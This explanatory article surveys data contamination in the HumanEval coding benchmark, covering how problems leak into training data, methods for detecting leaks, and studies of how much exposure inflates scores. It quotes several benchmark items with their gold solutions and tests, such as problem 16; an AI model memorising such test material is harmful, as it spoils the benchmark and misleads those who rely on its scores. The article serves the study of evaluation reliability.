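# Data contamination and the HumanEval coding benchmark

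## What HumanEval is, and three views of its contamination

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems used to measure how well language models write code. OpenAI published it in July 2021 together with Codex, a model whose production version powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, solved none. The test was soon widely used. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) found that every major model announcement of 2023 and 2024 that claimed advanced coding ability gave a score on HumanEval, on a similar 2021 set called MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), or on both. By then the best models were solving about 90% of HumanEval.

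People disagree about how much of that climb reflects programming skill. The problems and their solutions have been on the public internet since release, and developers train language models on data from there. Data contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or solutions, copied or paraphrased, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may pass a test by reproducing a memorized answer.

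### One problem and its score

Problem 16 in OpenAI's published file asks for a function that counts the distinct characters in a string. Like all the others, it has four parts. The signature, `def count_distinct_characters(string: str) -> int:`, fixes the function's name, input and output. A description in English says that upper and lower case count as the same character, and gives two examples (`'xyzXYZ'` has 3 distinct characters, `'Jerry'` has 4). The model receives the signature and the description and has to write the function body. The gold solution, which is the reference answer included with the problem, is `return len(set(string.lower()))`. The fourth part is a set of five unit tests, which run the model's program on fixed inputs and compare its output with the right answer. A program that skips the lower-casing step fails because it returns 2 for `'aaaaAAAAaaaa'` instead of 1.

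Chen and colleagues chose to run the model's program rather than compare its text with the gold solution, because many different programs do the same job and a text comparison would mark most of them wrong. Their problems have an average of 7.7 tests each and vary considerably in difficulty. The largest Codex model succeeded in 90% of its attempts to write a program that adds one to every number in a list, but in 0.5% of its attempts to write one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling cipher.

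The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's single attempt passes all the unit tests. It is one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues had the model write n attempts at each problem (200 in their runs), counted the number c that passed, and averaged over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

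The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. With k = 1, the bracket reduces to c/n, the success rate. Since there are 164 problems, each counts for 0.6 percentage points, and a three-point lead is about five problems. If a model has memorized a dozen problems it could not otherwise solve, its score would be more than seven points higher.

### How the problems get into training data

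OpenAI anticipated contamination when it created HumanEval. Codex was trained on code from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and GitHub already held solutions to existing exercises. Chen and colleagues noted that more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and that APPS, another new benchmark, drew partly on those problems. They therefore wrote HumanEval's problems by hand, but cautioned that this was "not a guarantee for problem novelty". Problem 23, for example, asks for the length of a string, and programmers had written its gold solution, `return len(string)`, many times before 2021.

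Writing the problems by hand also protected against contamination only for models whose training data predated the release. Codex was one, since OpenAI had collected its data in May 2020. HumanEval's dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, warns that the problems are "likely to be included in future dumps" of GitHub's code because they are published there.

The simplest route into training data is therefore a copy in a public repository. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere searched GitHub for the text of each HumanEval problem. Every problem had at least 43 hits, and the median was 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had forked the original dataset, so the counts overstate the number of independent sources. Still, a developer who scrapes GitHub would have to exclude dozens of copies to keep a problem out of the training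 data. The counts don't prove that any particular model trained on the copies. Researchers have also published altered versions, with the problems translated into other programming languages or with more tests, and a version on Hugging Face called *humaneval ruff formatted* differs from the original in spacing.

Paraphrases are harder to catch. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the places where benchmark problems appear reworded. Developers try to remove benchmark material before training, a step called decontamination, mostly by matching text. A common method, n-gram overlap, flags two passages if they share n consecutive words or tokens. Matton and colleagues argue that such filters work poorly on code. Renaming a variable changes the text but not what the program does, while "return true if string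 is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word but describe different tasks.

Synthetic training data, meaning examples written by another language model, can bring HumanEval problems into a training set unnoticed. In a typical pipeline, a developer collects programming prompts, has a model answer them and write unit tests, and keeps the answers that pass. If HumanEval problems are among the prompts, or the model has already absorbed them, the resulting data can contain reworded versions. Matton and colleagues found several in evol-instruct, a popular set of 110,000 synthetic prompts. For example, HumanEval has a problem called `x_or_y`, which returns x if n is a prime number and y otherwise. The closest match in evol-instruct keeps the function's name and both worked examples, including the numbers 7, 34 and 12, but uses wordier English and asks for the program in C++.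 The overlap strongly suggests that the prompt came from HumanEval.

Testing a model can also contaminate later training data. To run HumanEval on a commercial model, an outside tester has to send the descriptions to the company's servers. If the company later selects samples of real usage, pays people to annotate them and trains on the result, the training data can include HumanEval descriptions, often in the format the tester used. As evidence, Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system HumanEval descriptions that broke off partway. One ended while asking whether a string "is happy". The system added that a happy string has at least three letters and that any three in a row all differ, a definition specific to HumanEval that no one would guess. The system had therefore been exposed to the text somewhere. But an ordinary copy on GitHub would explain this as well as recycled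 test traffic would, and the printed examples show the system completing descriptions, with no gold solutions.

A developer can also put the test into the training data on purpose. Matton and colleagues note that the intention does not change what the score means.

### Three views of a high score

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a high HumanEval score is worth.

According to the leakage view, leaked copies inflate scores. This is plausible because the problems are everywhere, filters are weak, and a good HumanEval score brings a developer attention and money. There is also direct evidence. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found gold solutions in two large public training sets, the Pile and the Stack. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested base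 models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They showed each model a few solved problems and a new one, let it continue past its answer, and counted how many other HumanEval problems it wrote out in full, gold solution included. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark this way.

On the leakage view, such a model's HumanEval score is no evidence of ability, because it would look the same whether or not the model could program. This is right, but it doesn't show how much leakage inflates the score. A model that can recite `return len(string)` could surely also have written it unaided, and HumanEval has many problems like it.

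Developers' own reports support what may be called the filtering view, which holds that filtering removes most copies of test problems from the training data and that scores on the uncontaminated problems are valid. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scores 67.0% on HumanEval. OpenAI found a quarter of the problems in its training data and reported a score of 65.58% on the rest. On this view, the score on those remaining problems would have been much lower if GPT-4 had relied on recall. Two results from critics also support the filtering view. When Riddell and colleagues removed the problems whose solutions they had found, the ranking of the models they tested did not change. Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9.1% of HumanEval, while ERNIE reproduced 96.3%. When they counted every reproduced item as a wrong answer, DeepSeek's average over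 20 benchmarks fell by only 1.5 points, which suggests that a model can score well without having memorized its tests.

That average makes HumanEval look cleaner than it is, though. All four models in the study reproduced HumanEval more than any of the other 19 benchmarks, except for a set of near-identical sentence pairs in which a model can work out one sentence from the other. The bigger difficulty is that the problems left after filtering still include any contaminated ones the filter missed. A check for matching text would probably miss the C++ version of `x_or_y`, and the problem would then count as unseen. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) argues that such rewordings should count as contamination, since models trained on them reached GPT-4's level on HumanEval.

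Some researchers skip the check. *LNE-Blocking* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate models despite contamination, needs clean models to start from. It assumes that Llama 2, CodeLlama, CodeGen and Llama 3.1 never trained on HumanEval because their developers had used it as a test. Llama 3.1 came out three years after the problems were made public, so this is a large assumption to make without checking.

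On the overfitting view, copies hardly matter, because a model can become good at HumanEval's narrow kind of problem, and at little else, without ever seeing a HumanEval problem. Matton and colleagues make this case most fully, though they also believe that copies leak. They argue that only a limited number of short, self-contained, interview-style exercises can be written in Python. A synthetic training set with a hundred thousand of them may cover most of what HumanEval could test, and then it no longer matters whether the model is recalling or generalizing, because nothing on the test is new to it. In their trial, adding evol-instruct to a model's training raised its HumanEval score but left its score on a set of newly written problems unchanged.

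OpenAI had openly done something close to this in the original paper. Chen and colleagues gathered 10,000 problems from contest and interview-preparation sites, recast them in HumanEval's format, added about 40,000 more from open-source projects, and trained Codex further on all of them. The new model, Codex-S, scored 37.7% on HumanEval, up from 28.8%. It may have become better at turning descriptions into functions, but HumanEval scores alone cannot distinguish that from a better fit to HumanEval.

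Choosing between versions of a model has the same effect less visibly. Developers save many versions during training, and if they release whichever scores best on HumanEval, the benchmark has influenced which model is released even though no problem ever entered the training data. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. The best score will also partly reflect luck. If a model's true success rate on problems of this kind is 70%, its score on a random 164 of them has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the highest scorer among several equally able versions will lead by chance.

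Whether any of this counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. Matton and colleagues use the term for any procedure that leaves a test set no longer unseen, which includes the choice of versions. Qin and colleagues distinguish "benchleaking", when the test's own problems enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", when a developer optimizes toward a test without them. The distinction is worth keeping because the symptoms differ. A model trained on leaked problems may reproduce them when nobody gave them to it, whereas the sign of overfitting is high scores that fail to carry over to altered or newly written problems.

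The three views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether HumanEval is in the training data, including in forms that text matching misses. The leakage view depends on its being there, the filtering view depends on developers having caught most of it, and the overfitting view could be right either way. The second is how much exposure raises a score. If the gain is a point or two, the filtering view largely holds even if copies are common. The third is what happens to scores when someone rewrites or replaces the problems. Memorized answers should fail once the task changes, whereas a model that has overfitted to the genre might solve a reworded HumanEval problem and do worse only on a different kind of problem.

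## Whether HumanEval is in the training data

Searching the training data is the most direct way to check whether it contains HumanEval, but few developers publish theirs. Riddell and colleagues therefore searched two public collections, the Pile and StarCoderData. The Pythia and CodeGen-NL models were trained on the Pile, a mixture of text and code. StarCoderBase was trained on StarCoderData, which is a filtered part of the Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code.

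### Searching for gold solutions

A training file often holds many functions, so comparing whole files would hide a match among unrelated code. Riddell and colleagues instead slid a window as long as the gold solution along each file, one character at a time. They scored the text in each window by its edit distance from the gold solution, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. On their scale, 100 means identical, and code that scores 70 usually no longer resembles the gold solution.

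Edit distance is a poor guide when variables have been renamed, so for each problem the researchers passed the 500 best-scoring stretches to Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos turns each program into a syntax tree, which keeps the structure of the code but drops names and spacing, and measures how many short pieces of the two trees match. The final score is the higher of the edit-distance and Dolos scores. In one MBPP example, a programmer had commented out almost the whole function, so it scored 0 on Dolos but 91 on edit distance. In another, a function that checks a graph for repeated entries had the same structure as a gold solution to a problem about repeated numbers. It scored 79 on edit distance and 93 on Dolos.

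A problem counts as matched if its best score is 100. By that standard, the Pile contains solutions to 20 of the 164 HumanEval problems and StarCoderData contains solutions to 31, although the Stack's creators had already used string matching to filter out HumanEval and MBPP.

Models do much better on the matched problems. StarCoderBase-15.5B, the largest of its series, solved 20 of the 31 matched problems and 30 of the other 133. Its score is 30.5% on all 164 problems and 22.6% without the matched ones. If exposure explains the whole gap, the model would have solved only about 7 of the 31 without exposure, so exposure added about 13 problems, or 7.9 points, to its score. Weaker models lost a larger share of their scores when the matched problems were removed. Pythia-12B fell from 9.8% to 4.2%, and CodeGen-NL-16B from 14.6% to 8.3%.

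### Copies and coincidences

Those 13 problems may have nothing to do with leakage. The Pile dates from 2020, and Chen and colleagues tested two models trained on it, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, in the July 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval. Because The Pile is older than the benchmark's release, none of its 20 matches can be a leaked copy, and all of them are code that people had written for other purposes.

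The examples in the preprint by Riddell and colleagues show how this happens.

| HumanEval problem | Gold solution | Code found in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | `return x + y` | `return x + y` |
| Find the greatest common divisor | `while b: a, b = b, a % b` and `return a` | The same |
| Count collisions between two lines of n cars | `return n**2` | `return n**2` |
| Multiply the last digits of two numbers | `return abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)` | `return abs(fa - f0) < abs(fb - f0)` |

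The divisor solution is Euclid's algorithm, which programmers had written many times before 2021. The hard part of the car problem is seeing that each of n cars meets each of n others, so the answer is n squared. A model would not learn this from seeing `return n**2` in an unrelated file.

The last row is a false positive because the two lines have the same shape but compute different things. The preprint lists 18 HumanEval problems with ten or more perfect matches in the Stack and prints one piece of matching code for each. In at least six cases, the printed match is a false positive because the code does a different job. For instance, a problem about counting the digit 7 in certain multiples of 11 and 13 matched the FizzBuzz exercise, which prints words in place of multiples of 3 and 5.

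Riddell and colleagues acknowledge the false positives and that the search also misses some solutions. It looked for only one correct solution per problem, though many exist, and covered only the Python part of StarCoderData and the GitHub part of the Pile. The counts of 20 and 31 could therefore be too high or too low as measures of exposure.

They are even weaker as measures of leakage, because the search ignored the problem descriptions, which distinguish a leaked copy from a coincidence. If a file contains `return n**2` under a paragraph about infinitely sturdy cars, it came from HumanEval. Riddell and colleagues ignored the descriptions because they reasoned that a model only has to produce the solution, so having seen the description would not help it much. Searching for solutions alone also makes it less surprising that some matches survived the Stack's filter, since deleting every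 file containing `return x + y` would remove a lot of ordinary code.

StarCoderData is newer than HumanEval, and GitHub holds dozens of copies of every problem, so some of StarCoderData's 31 matches may well be real copies. The scores help somewhat in judging how much those copies mattered, but only once it is clear that the matched problems aren't simply easier. Short, common solutions are more likely both to appear in a corpus and to be written by a model that has never seen them.

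For MBPP, Riddell and colleagues have a good control. Of the 500 MBPP problems they used, 104 match StarCoderData and 18 match the Pile, with only two in common. CodeGen-NL-16B trained on the Pile, so its score on the 104 indicates how hard they are for a model that has mostly not seen their solutions. It solved 11.5% of them, well below its 19.6% on the whole set. StarCoderBase-15.5B, which trained on StarCoderData, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. The 104 problems are not easy, so exposure probably helped StarCoderBase solve them.

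The same clean comparison isn't possible with HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with matches in the Pile are also among the 31 with matches in StarCoderData. CodeGen-NL-16B did far better on those 31 problems (48.4%) than on the rest (6.8%), but it had trained on matching code for about half of the 31.

The published figures do allow a rougher check on the 15 problems that match only in StarCoderData. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 15 of the 31 problems that match in StarCoderData and 12 of the 20 that match in the Pile. Only four of those 20 match in the Pile alone, so the model solved at least 8 problems that match in both corpora. It therefore solved between 3 and 7 of the 15 that match only in StarCoderData. By the same arithmetic, StarCoderBase-15.5B solved between 4 and 8 of them. Among the 129 problems that match in neither corpus, CodeGen-NL-16B solved at most 9 and StarCoderBase-15.5B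 at least 26.

The 15 problems look easier than average even for a model with no known exposure to their solutions, and the exposed model solved at most five more of them. At least 12 of StarCoderBase's 20 successes on matched problems came from the overlap, where the matching code was circulating before HumanEval existed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that leaked copies account for much less than 7.9 points of StarCoderBase's score.

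### Unusually uniform answers

When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to look for contamination in what the model writes. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs only this output. A language model can write most functions in many ways when its settings allow some randomness. If it still writes nearly the same program every time, it may be reproducing one it has memorized.

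To measure this, Dong and colleagues take the model's answer with randomness switched off, call it s₀, and draw 50 more answers with randomness on. They then compute the share of the samples that stay close to s₀:

$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha \cdot l\right]$$

n is the number of samples, ED is edit distance counted in tokens (the word fragments that models process), l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, and α sets how much difference to tolerate. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method flags a problem as contaminated if Peak exceeds a chosen threshold.

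An extended version by Dong and colleagues shows the effect on problem 122, which asks for the sum of the numbers with at most two digits among the first k in a list. Before training on the gold solution, CodeLlama-7B wrote a different program almost every time. After two passes over that solution, which is a single line of code, most of its answers were minor variations on the line. When the researchers trained it on a reworded solution instead, it mostly repeated that version. The test can therefore detect paraphrased contamination, which a search for the gold solution's text would miss.

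Dong and colleagues then applied a strict version of the test to ChatGPT, flagging a problem only if more than a fifth of the samples were identical to s₀. They flagged 23.8% of HumanEval for the June 2023 version and 41.5% for the November version. They flagged none of 90 easy Codeforces problems published after the model's training data ended. They also rebuilt HumanEval with new function signatures, different worked examples and descriptions in German, French and Chinese, and flagged 10% to 11% of the rebuilt problems.

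Dong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT probably trained on HumanEval and that the contamination grew over time. That is plausible, but a model can also repeat an answer without having trained on the problem, if it gives that answer a high probability. They argue that identical samples are very unlikely by chance, because if each token has a probability of 0.95, two samples will share the same 100 tokens less than 1% of the time. But many HumanEval solutions are far shorter, and for a five-token answer such as `return x + y`, the same calculation gives 77%.

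The Codeforces comparison is inconclusive because ChatGPT solved only 6% to 8% of those problems, and a model's answers naturally vary more when its confidence is low. The rebuilt HumanEval is a better control because the tasks are the same, though a German description may also lower a model's confidence. Higher confidence could also explain some of the rise between the two versions, since ChatGPT's HumanEval score went from 61% to 72% over the same period.

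The method makes errors in both directions. When Dong and colleagues tried it on code models they had contaminated themselves, it was right 71.5% of the time. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, did the same with small models of 70 to 410 million parameters and found that the method usually misses contamination unless the model has memorized its training examples word for word. In the HumanEval trials on the largest of these models, Sela mixed 32 problems into the training data and used the method to try to tell them from 32 unseen ones. With one copy of each problem, the method was right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. With ten copies, its accuracy reached 84% under one training method but stayed at 50% under another that adjusts far fewer of the model's weights.

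Simpler checks based on the probability the model assigns to the problem text did better in most of these trials, but they require access to those probabilities. Larger models memorize more readily, so checking how much the answers vary may miss less contamination in a model like ChatGPT, but varied answers are still weak evidence that training data is clean.

### Models that recite the benchmark

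The base-model experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids both the coincidental matches of the corpus search and the ambiguity of uniform answers. Qin and colleagues let each model write up to 1,024 tokens, well past its answer, and checked the output for HumanEval problems that were not in the prompt. A base model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, here a series of solved problems, so it tends to write more problems after its answer.

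Their rule counts a match only if the model writes the full signature and description, including any worked examples, followed by the full gold solution. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a single renamed variable disqualifies the match, and so does a different program that passes the tests.

In one run, the prompt ended with problem 66. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. Problem 67 asks how many mangoes are in a basket of fruit, and OpenAI's description introduces the examples with the misspelled phrase "for examble". ERNIE and MiMo-V2.5-Base, a model from Xiaomi, both reproduced the misspelling, and this can't be a coincidence. The order of the problems also suggests that ERNIE trained on the benchmark file itself or a complete copy of it.

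The table shows the share of HumanEval problems for which each model recited the description, and the share for which it recited both the description and the gold solution. The last column gives each model's HumanEval score after Qin and colleagues marked as wrong every problem for which it recited both. They call this the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Descriptions recited | Recited with gold solution | HumanEval score | Anti-Hack score |
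|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 98.2% | 96.3% | 100.00 | 3.66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 78.0% | 73.8% | 98.78 | 25.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 22.0% | 9.1% | 76.37 | 67.84 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 18.9% | 6.7% | 88.72 | 82.62 |

All four models had therefore trained on at least part of HumanEval. Even DeepSeek's model, one of the two least contaminated, reproduced the descriptions of 36 problems word for word, and paragraph-long descriptions don't match exactly by accident. But the models differ greatly in how much of the benchmark they memorized, so its presence on the internet doesn't by itself determine how contaminated a model will be.

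The Anti-Hack score is best understood as a lower bound on the model's ability, because it removes credit for every recited problem, including those the model could plainly have solved on its own, such as adding two numbers. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 problems, so it could score at most 6 out of 164, or 3.66%, which is what it scored. An expert programmer who had also memorized the benchmark would get the same score. Even the lower bound holds only if the remaining problems are uncontaminated.

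The Anti-Hack score can depend on an arbitrary choice of reference solutions. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but many more tests. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ descriptions, but it recited both the description and the gold solution for only 6.1%, because the two datasets' reference programs can differ. Its Anti-Hack score is about 4% when the researchers compare against HumanEval's reference solutions and 78.66% when they compare against those in HumanEval+.

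On the problems they did not recite, the two less contaminated models scored almost the same as on the full benchmark, with DeepSeek's model solving about 75% and Tencent's about 89%. The problems they could recite in full therefore seem to have raised their scores very little.

That doesn't rule out contamination in the remaining problems, and Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches doesn't prove the data is clean. A model may have memorized a solution but never produce it because nothing in the prompt triggers it. ERNIE could continue from one problem to the next in file order, but a model trained on single problems scattered across repositories would have no order to follow. The strict rule also excludes near-copies, and the gap between DeepSeek's 22.0% and 9.1% shows that a model can have memorized a description without reproducing the official answer. Reworded problems would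 escape detection entirely, so *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* uses a language model to search the training data for them.

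## How much exposure raises a HumanEval score

The largest gains on record come from training a model on reworded versions of the test itself. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each HumanEval problem with different names, coding style and implementation, while keeping what the program does. If a text-matching check flagged the new version as a copy, they had the model rewrite it again, up to a fixed number of attempts, so the paraphrases they kept were ones that n-gram overlap misses. They also translated the problems into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java, and trained two sizes of CodeLlama on each set.

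| Further training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Python paraphrases | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

After training on the Python paraphrases, the larger model solved about 74 more problems than before. Even the C translations added about 20 problems.

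These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the effect on ordinary models. The extra training used only versions of the test, and in a parallel experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the researchers made 16 passes over the paraphrases. In ordinary training, a stray copy from GitHub is mixed in with billions or trillions of other tokens and often appears long before training ends. The gain is also measured against CodeLlama without the extra training, so it includes whatever the model would have learned from 164 unrelated exercises in the same format.

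Yang and colleagues built a detector to find paraphrases in real training data. For each test problem, it retrieves the training examples with the most similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of those examples is the same problem reworded. In a trial on 200 pairs of problems, half of them paraphrases, the detector made almost no mistakes, while a 10-gram check caught none of the paraphrases.

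The detector flagged 31 HumanEval problems (18.9%) in a sample of the Stack, 26 in a sample of StarCoderData and 14 (8.5%) in a sample of RedPajama, another public training set. It also flagged 21 (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 synthetic examples. Some of these matches may be coincidences. The paper's example from CodeAlpaca is summing the numbers from 1 to n, and its example from RedPajama is converting a number to another base. Both are standard exercises, and GPT-4's judgment that two problems are the same doesn't show that one came from the other.

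### Cleaning real datasets

A more realistic test is to remove the overlap from a dataset that developers use, then train again. In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) did this with three datasets for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They suspected leakage because the choice of dataset greatly affected scores on HumanEval but had little effect on LiveCodeBench, whose maintainers keep adding new problems from programming contests.

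For each HumanEval problem, the researchers found the training example that shared the largest fraction of the problem's n-grams, then averaged these fractions over the benchmark. Most datasets averaged around 5%. The researchers removed examples from the three suspect datasets until their averages also reached that level, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions.

| Dataset | Average overlap | Examples removed | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
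|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Feedback | 30.5% → 4.6% | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2% → 4.9% | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9% → 4.8% | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

Code-Feedback is the clearest case of leakage. Trained without about 2,200 of its 66,000 examples, the model solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems but did slightly better on LiveCodeBench, so those examples had been helping with HumanEval in particular.

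The evidence from the other two datasets is less convincing. Cleaning them lowered the HumanEval score by only four and three problems, which could be chance variation between training runs. LiveCodeBench scores also fell, so some of the removed examples may have been useful training. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct had the most overlap of the three datasets, yet cleaning it lowered the HumanEval score by a third as many problems as cleaning Code-Feedback did. The amount of matching text evidently does not reliably predict how much it inflates a score.

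Wang and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some leaked problems. Training on the cleaned Magicoder data still gave 65.9% on HumanEval and 13.0% on LiveCodeBench, whereas training on 40,000 examples they selected for complexity, quality and variety gave 54.9% and 16.5%. But the cleaned data could produce the same pattern without leaks if it contained many HumanEval-style exercises.

The trial by Matton and colleagues has the same ambiguity. When they added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data for Cohere's Command R Refresh model, its HumanEval score rose by 9 points, or about 15 problems. Its MBPP score rose by 2 points, and its score on their newly written problems didn't change. Leakage would explain this, because a paraphrase of a HumanEval problem helps mainly with that problem. Narrow practice would also explain it, because evol-instruct is full of short exercises like HumanEval's.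 The new problems are also harder, so a model could get better at easy exercises without solving more of the new problems. Matton and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

A rough count suggests that known paraphrases can't account for the whole gain. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged paraphrases of 13 HumanEval problems in a version of the evol-instruct code data with 78,300 examples. If Command R had failed all 13 before the extra training and solved them all afterwards, they would have added 8 points to its score. But it solved well over half of HumanEval before that training, so it could probably already solve many of the 13. The rest of the gain presumably came from paraphrases that the detector missed or from practice on similar exercises.

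### The developers' reply

Developers usually reply by pointing to the score on the problems they did not flag. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored only 1.4 points lower on those problems than on the whole benchmark, which implies a score of about 71% on the flagged quarter. Even if exposure explains the whole difference, it helped GPT-4 solve only about two more problems.

Contaminated problems that OpenAI missed would make this difference look too small. The company's check looked for 50-character strings from each problem, which a reworded copy would rarely contain. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tried a 50-character check on training examples that posed the same task as an MBPP problem, and it caught 0.27% of them (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). Some developers now use broader filters. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it supplements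 n-gram matching with searches for similar meaning and checks by a model.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argue that developers have underestimated the effect because they flag the wrong problems. They measure it with the same subtraction, which they call the estimated performance gain:

$$\text{EPG} = \text{score on all problems} - \text{score on unflagged problems}$$

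The researchers tried several ways of flagging problems as contaminated, each with many thresholds. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold at which the estimated gain in score was largest relative to its standard error. On HumanEval, the most reliable method divided the longest run of tokens a problem shares with the training data by the problem's length. For Llama 1 65B, the estimated gain was 18 points, or about 30 problems.

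That estimate is probably too high. The chosen threshold flagged a problem once the matching run covered about a tenth of it, so a stock phrase or a common line of code could be enough. Easy problems probably contain more of both, and a model would do better on them even without a leak. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result also pushes the estimate up. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a search over flagging methods can favour ones that pick out easy problems. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that 8-token matches flagged so much of HumanEval that the company could not estimate the gain.

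Microsoft researchers tested whether similar training exercises had inflated the HumanEval score of phi-1, a small coding model, by removing those exercises and retraining it. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on 879,500 short Python exercises written by GPT-3.5 had raised the score from 29% to 50.6%. A 13-gram check matched four HumanEval problems to these exercises, but all four matches were false positives. The researchers then compared embeddings and syntax trees, which catch similar programs with different wording, and removed between 42,500 and 354,000 exercises depending on how strictly they defined a match. The retrained model still scored 50.6% with the lightest pruning. With the heaviest, it scored 45.1%, solving nine fewer problems and losing about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

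The phi-1 results also show that comparing scores on problems with and without a close match in the training data can exaggerate the effect of contamination. Under the strictest definition of a match, 71 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 81.7% of those and 26.9% of the others. StarCoder, which had not trained on the exercises, solved 57.7% of the 71 and 29.0% of the others, so the 71 are much easier. Phi-1 still solved 74.6% of them after it was retrained without the matches.

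This is good evidence that close copies among the exercises did not produce most of phi-1's gain. It doesn't rule out overfitting, because even the heaviest pruning left more than 500,000 exercises in HumanEval's format. Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51% on these problems, compared with 51% and 34% on HumanEval. They cite the new results in phi-1's favour, but its lead nearly disappeared on unfamiliar problems, which is what overfitting to HumanEval would cause. Fifty problems are too few to settle whether phi-1 was overfitted.

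### Repetition and forgetting

Copies of benchmark questions that appear early in training matter less if the model later forgets them. To test this, Bordt and colleagues, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), scattered benchmark questions through the training data of new models and compared accuracy on those questions and on others kept out of training. The advantage grew with model size and the number of repetitions. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, including a question once raised accuracy on the included questions by as much as 3 percentage points.

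The advantage faded as training continued on fresh data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed this, but found that questions repeated 144 times still gave a significant advantage after further training on 100 tokens per parameter.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly with only a slight preference for the right option, whereas HumanEval requires it to write a whole program. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied a closer equivalent, the MATH benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but jumped at around 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had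 memorized solutions without learning the mathematics.

GitHub also holds about 100 copies of a typical HumanEval problem, but the threshold doesn't carry over directly. For the largest model in the MATH study, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the training data, far more than HumanEval would normally occupy in a modern corpus. On the other hand, larger models memorize more readily, and many HumanEval solutions are very short. Schaeffer and colleagues show why length matters. When a model has memorized a solution imperfectly, its chance of reproducing all T tokens falls roughly as

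$$P(T) \approx e^{-E \cdot T}$$

where E is the model's remaining error per token. If E is 0.05, the chance is about 61% for a ten-token answer and less than one in a million for a 300-token one. A one-line HumanEval solution could therefore survive at a level of exposure that leaves a long MATH solution out of reach.

Fresh data weakened the effect in this study too, and so did fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of the test solutions when the original data contained fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened them when the data contained more, apparently because the models forgot solutions they had memorized.

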